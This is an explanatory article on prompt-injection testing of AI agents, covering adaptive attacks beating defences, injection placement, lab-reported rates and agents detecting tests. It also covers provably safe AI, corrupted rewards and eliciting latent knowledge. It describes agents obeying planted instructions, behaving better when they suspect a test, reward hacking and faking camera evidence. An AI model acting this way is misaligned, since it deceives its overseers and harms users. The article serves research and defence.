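Training a model to resist attacks didn't help much either. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it, and the search raised the attack success rate to 96%. An attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded against StruQ in every case. The attacker also got past Data Sentinel, a detector that had reportedly missed almost nothing, and switched the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy. The two jailbreak defences failed at least 96% of the time.

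The limits of fixed tests are clearest in the results for GPT-5 Mini. With no defence, the model resisted every fixed attack, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Resisting the fixed attacks was therefore no evidence that the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

MELON runs the agent twice and assumes that any action taken in both runs came from planted text and not from the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat this defence in 76% of cases without a description of how it worked, by finding text that happened to trigger the action only in the first run. When given a description, the search targeted such text directly and succeeded in 95% of cases.

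More than 500 people also attacked the agents in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best contestant who tried all 29 had a success rate of 75%.

These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. The search had access to a detector's confidence score, and the contestants could watch the agent work. A real attacker may get only one chance to email a particular victim, though anyone can buy the same product and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors still stop some unsophisticated attacks. They did not test CaMeL and similar designs because most of their attacks were bound to fail against agents whose plans can't be changed by planted text once made.

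### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. This is a large improvement against a single attempt, but at a 0.4% success rate, an attacker who could try 500 times would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

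However, repeated attempts are often far from independent. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average because it always works in one situation out of 100 and never works in the other 99. An attacker who picks one situation at random and tries 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that independence would imply.

VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, the chance would have reached that level after about eight. Some situations must be much harder to attack than others, so repeated failures in one of them are a sign that the next attempt will probably fail too.

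An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than it would if the attempts were independent. Against Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly turned them into text that worked. A test that stops after one attempt misses this. In the benchmark from *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, the attacker sees the agent's replies and changes its approach over several rounds. Its success rate is 0% to 1% when only the first round is counted.

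Attacks on different agents don't succeed independently either. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest with 1,433 winning attacks, many of which used the same few kinds of persuasion. The approach that worked on an agent approving expenses also worked on one ordering industrial supplies. If a company has 50 agents, the same trick could therefore work on many of them.

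A test in which every attack fails does not show that the true success rate is zero. In a coding test, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. If there were only 200 attempts and they were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the true success rate. At that rate, 100 more attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested, and nobody can randomly sample attacks that have not been invented yet.

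### Where the planted text is

*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obeyed identical text planted in different places. The researchers built 30 long tasks in coding, office work and AgentDojo's settings, with 36 places to plant text. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the text, so runs in which it never opened the file didn't lower the rate.

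These are some of the results for GPT-5.4 as a coding agent:

| Location of the text | Secretly list all files | Write insecure database code | Copy the system's account file |
|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |

The average in the first column is 49%, but that figure is inaccurate both for a project where outsiders can edit the README and for one where they can change only code. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. GPT-5.4 never followed an instruction to delete the account file when the instruction was in one of these four places, but followed it 67% of the time when it was in a tool's description.

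Results varied just as much between kinds of work. GPT-5 Mini never followed the hidden instructions in the AgentDojo tasks, but it did so 19% of the time in coding and 21.5% in office work, so testing it only on AgentDojo would have missed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them 67% of the time in coding and 19% in AgentDojo tasks, while GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models stayed at or below 2.6% in all three.

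A deployment's risk also depends on what the agent reads. If an agent obeys 80% of the instructions it finds in README files but opens those files in only 5% of runs, instructions planted there succeed in 4% of runs. If it obeys only 30% of the instructions in data files but opens those files in 80% of runs, instructions planted there succeed in 24% of runs, so the data files pose the greater risk even though the agent obeys them less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar reading pattern, opening README and TODO files in under 5% of runs and code and data files in 77% to 88%.

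The newest models' low rates apply only to the fixed attack text that every model received. Guo and colleagues also trained a small model to write attacks, practicing only against the much older GPT-4o. On 30 new cases, its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 a third of the time, while three standard attacks never succeeded.

When an attack on GPT-5.4 failed, the agent usually ignored the hidden instructions (67%) instead of openly rejecting them (33%). If the agent ignores an attack silently, the user gets no warning and the attacker can keep trying.

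### The rates that laboratories publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from accounts of those results by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*) and Cross (2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Both companies have since released newer models.

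| Model | Date in 2026 | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | screen control, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | the same, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | text planted in tool results, average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
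| GPT-6 Sol | October | planted text, OpenAI's tests | 2.87% |

The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol come from different tests, so they don't show that Fable 5 is seven times as secure. Fable 5's figure is for coding, where Anthropic's earlier model also did far better than it did when using a screen, and GPT-6 Sol's is for OpenAI's own set of tests. The attackers also differed, and any model looks good against a weak attacker.

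How successful attacks are counted can matter even more. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of breaking a scenario. If it is the share of scenarios that anyone broke in 200 attempts, the result is excellent.

OpenAI also publishes much lower failure rates for *direct* injection, in which the user tries to override instructions that should take priority. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of these attacks, which came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01%. These rates don't apply to an agent reading a stranger's email. TechRepublic adds that even the indirect rates measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product.

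Comparisons between a company's own models are more reliable if the tests stayed the same. The attack success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5, about a fifth of the 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's drop from 3.77% to 2.87% helps less against a persistent attacker, who would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts at the higher rate and a 95% chance at the lower.

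### Whether the problem can be solved

The 2024 paper AgentDojo said that stopping stronger attacks would probably require "significant breakthroughs" in models' ability to tell instructions from data. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advised developers to limit the damage a model can do when an injection succeeds. OpenAI wrote the same month that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

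Tests can show that a defence fails, but no amount of testing can show that it will always work. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try as hard as they can to break their own defence and make it easy for outsiders to try. A low attack success rate after a serious, well-funded attempt is useful evidence, and much better than a low rate on a public list of old attacks. But where one successful attack would be very harmful, restricting what the agent can do, as CaMeL does, makes more sense than relying on the rate staying low.

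### Agents that recognise a test

These rates apply in use only if the agent behaves as it did in the test. An agent might suspect a test because a company's name is invented or an inbox is unusually tidy, and take more care as a result. Suppose it obeys 0.5% of planted instructions when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%, but the rate in use could be nearly 5%.

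OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers metagaming, a related behaviour in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on test awareness. The same caution makes sense for injection tests. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though it may not write down that suspicion. They can also make tests more realistic. For example, OpenAI ran some of its alignment tests on simulations of its internal coding traffic.

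## Proposals to prove advanced AI safe from a model of the world

An agent that can recognise a test may pass every test and still be unsafe in use. This is partly why Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI systems to provide mathematical guarantees. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

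### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal adds three parts to an AI system:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output instead of the AI's inner workings.

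Suppose a warehouse uses such a system to drive a forklift, and the specification limits the chance of hitting someone to one in a million per hour. The world model has to cover how the forklift brakes and how people walk. It also has to cover what the forklift's laser scanner outputs when a person is standing behind a pallet, because the AI's next action depends on that output. If the verifier checks actions one at a time, it needs everyone's current position, which it gets from the same scanner.

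Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The lowest level has no explicit model, and the next uses a trained black-box simulator. Higher levels use causal models that experts have audited, then models proven to follow from the laws of physics. At the highest level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary. The paper suggests that engineers might reach this level for sensors while using weaker models for social behaviour. A sensor's electronics might meet that standard, but the link between a camera image and the scene can't, because in some possible world the camera is pointing at a photograph.

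The paper gives a simple formula for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A forklift that takes ten steps a second takes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million per step, the guarantee for that hour is only 96.5%. To meet the specification, ε would have to be about one in 36 billion. By the rule of three, confirming that from data alone would take about 3 million hours without an error in the model, as long as testing the forklift directly.

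The comparison slightly understates the advantages of world models, because many errors in a model are harmless and engineers can test some parts of it separately. They can also reuse the model when they replace the AI, as long as the new AI doesn't take the forklift into situations where the model is less accurate. But a verifier can't supply the value of ε, so engineers have to get it another way.

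### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proofs are the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their view, physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and even an AI that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

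Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the more cautious 2024 paper, which expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and simple enough for people to understand.

Critics of these proposals accept that programmers can prove things about software. They object that nobody has a complete set of rules for chemistry or biology, and that even with complete rules, a proof would need accurate measurements of the world's present state. In a system where small errors double every second, predicting ten seconds further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise.

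Proving that an AI's designs will never harm anyone's health would be especially hard, because the proof would need a model of how any molecule affects the human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that about 40% of human RNA is still a mystery and that such a model would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

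Their main reply is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. The forklift's model can allow for a person moving in any direction at any speed up to 3 m/s, instead of predicting where they will walk. The verifier then has to show that the forklift is safe however the person moves within that limit. If the forklift takes two seconds to stop, it has to allow for a person coming 6 m closer in that time, as well as for its own stopping distance. A limit on speed is much easier to defend than a prediction of behaviour. However, the forklift may not be able to move at all in a busy aisle, and the proof still assumes that the scanner has detected everyone.

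A verifier can also use several models, weighted by how well each fits the data. This protects against choosing the wrong model, provided at least one is close to the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, and that the ideal way of weighing all possible models takes too much computation. They expect approximations to improve.

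Another reply is to monitor the model during operation and stop the forklift if the scanner's readings don't fit the model. But a scanner that misses someone in dark clothing gives readings that fit an empty scene, so the monitoring wouldn't stop the forklift.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a plan only needs a model that is accurate along one route to a goal, while a safety proof has to cover every way the plan could cause harm. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe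 decisions.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agent would measure how much the two models differ and correct itself when its behaviour departs from the specification. The parts exist in separate research projects, but the combined system is still only a proposal.

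Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough for an AI that can act anywhere. The case for these proofs is much better in a narrow domain such as a warehouse.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

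Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has moved towards narrower domains. The programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Its first plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks a proof before allowing an action.

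In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) why the programme was dropping its machine-learning work. He expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary abilities soon, so a dedicated team would add much less than he had once thought. Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised plan of May 2026, describes these changes:

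- The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools that help AI agents write models and proofs.
- It no longer expects timely international agreement on gatekeepers, and aims instead to make society more resilient.
- Its applications start with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools improve.

Ammann wants to certify physical systems using a main controller, a backup controller and a run-time monitor that would check whether observations fit the mathematical model. But her main evidence that proofs work outside the laboratory comes from software. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. These tests are good evidence that verified software resists hacking, but they don't show that the helicopter's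 sensors would be accurate in fog.

### Proofs that cover every input

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the "world" in the proof can be a computer, and chip designers publish rules for what each instruction does. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. As Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains, such proofs used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, and the AI model Claude wrote the proofs.

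The team began with existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude then proved that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed check. The proofs cover 239 places where a test passes data to a library. A separate proof checker, Rocq, confirmed each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

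The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The proof's only assumption about inputs is the size limit, so it covers them all, including any that an attacker might design. Distribution shift can't invalidate the proof, because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

The proof still depends on other assumptions:

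- The computer behaves like the model, which has a RISC-V processor, a simplified Linux, a fixed amount of memory and one thread of execution.
- Rocq is correct.
- Real programs call the library in the way the test does.
- The property is the one that matters. A library that never crashes can still give the wrong answer.

Engineers can reduce some of these assumptions. Most servers don't use RISC-V, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are far more common. Both projects analyse the compiled program, so they don't have to assume that the compiler translated the source code correctly. Choosing the right property to prove is harder to automate. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes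 choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

A proof over all inputs can't establish what a camera image shows. Suppose a car uses a library that decodes images. A proof can show that the library will decode any file under 64 MB without crashing, because a crash depends only on the file and the computer. It can't show that the car's software will correctly detect a lorry ahead, because that also depends on the road. If fog hides the lorry completely, the camera may produce the same file as it would on an empty foggy road. The software has to give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

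In a similar software example from Tegmark's talk, his group extracted an algorithm for addition from a neural network and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the network's training data. The proof was possible because the correct sum depends only on the program's input, the numbers being added.

### When an agent's rewards are false

The forklift and the car don't try to get false readings, though a robot's movements can invalidate its calibration as a side effect. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns to get as much reward as it can, and false readings can become its goal. If a faulty sensor reports a high reward, training strengthens whatever behaviour led to that reading.

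*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and so gets the maximum reward for as long as it stays there.

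In this model, each state s has a true reward R(s) from 0 to 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, C(s, R(s)), where the *corruption function* C can change the true value differently in each state. The agent's *regret* in an environment is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for that environment would. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the environments it might face.

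The *no-free-lunch theorem* applies if the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every length of time,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

No agent, however intelligent, can do more than twice as well by this measure as the worst possible agent.

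The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image, the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees the same thing in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both, and a high true reward in one means a low true reward in the other.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 when it stands in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. These rewards are true in one environment, but in another the true rewards are swapped. If the robot spends k of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking, its regret is 100 − k in the first environment and k in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 50. Always standing in the shower has a worst-case regret of 100, the highest possible. Splitting the time equally reduces this to 50, and no amount of learning can improve on that.

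The theorem allows any corruption at all, which is far more than most real sensors suffer. Everitt and colleagues therefore add an assumption that some states are safe from corruption and at most q of the others are corrupt. (They reject a limit on the size of the error, because in their examples a state with the highest observed reward can be worth nothing.)

This assumption alone is not enough. The team proves that there are still environments in which an ordinary reward-maximising agent has close to the maximum possible regret. With 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, its long-run regret can be 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly. It eventually settles on whichever state seems best, even if that state is corrupt, because each state provides information only about its own reward and the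 agent has no other observations to check it against.

#### Richer data

A guarantee becomes possible if the agent can learn about a state while it is somewhere else. The shower robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

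- The agent can observe that state's reward from a safe state.
- It can observe that reward from more than 2q states, so that the correct reports outnumber the corrupt ones.

They compare four sources of evidence:

| Source | What the agent learns about | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | the state it is in | only if no state is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | states a few steps away | often not |
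| Stories about what people value | any state, from many places | plausibly |
| Occasional careful evaluation by a person | any state, from a safe place such as the lab | plausibly |

The proof assumes that errors depend on the state the agent is in, not on the state it is asking about. This fits a faulty sensor but not a person who always misjudges the same situation, because that person will make the same mistake wherever the agent is when it asks.

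The theorem also guarantees only that learning finishes eventually. The paper's upper limit on the expected time is based on an agent that moves at random. With 100 states, four actions and at most ten steps on average to get between any two states, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. A sensible agent should be much faster, but the theorem doesn't establish how much faster.

#### Less optimisation

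If richer data aren't available, an agent can reduce the damage by not always choosing the highest observed reward. A *quantilising* agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, then stays there. If there are N states, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), and the average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the limit on regret is about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that always choose the best-looking state. If 10% of states are corrupt, the limit rises to 0.53. The result requires high rewards to be common and the agent to be able to stay in any state it chooses. It also limits only average regret. In the first example, about 32 states might pass the threshold, so the agent has roughly a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one and getting no true reward from then on. That risk may be acceptable for a robot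 that bakes cakes, but not where a single failure would be a disaster.

### The diamond in the vault

An agent may be able to create false observations as well as find them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report's main example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners judge each of the AI's plans by whether a camera still shows the diamond afterwards. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets a good rating, but so does one that lets a thief take it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

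More cameras make this harder, but an AI that can tamper with one may be able to tamper with all of them. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, q is then as large as the number of cameras. A run-time monitor that compares the images with a world model won't detect a good enough picture, because the images match what the model predicts for a safe diamond.

But to plan such a trick, the AI has to predict both what will happen to the diamond and what the camera will show. The report therefore examines whether people could train a *reporter*, a second program that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

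People can label training data only for cases they understand, and two different reporters would answer all of those correctly. One reports what the AI's internal activity indicates about the diamond, while the other works out what a person watching the camera would believe. They disagree only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases people would give the wrong label or none. The report describes many ways to favour the first, honest reporter and gives a possible counterexample to each.

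The problem may still be solvable in practice, since a counterexample only has to be possible, not likely. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested some partial solutions in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether something happened, but tampering can make all of them positive even when it didn't happen. A detector has to separate the real successes from the faked ones, using a language model that can predict the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

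Detectors like these need trustworthy examples to learn from, such as cases where someone opened the vault and looked. Their use also assumes that real and faked successes leave different traces inside the model, and that the differences found in the trusted examples carry over to cases nobody can check. An AI that finds a new way to fake the camera image could make that assumption false too.
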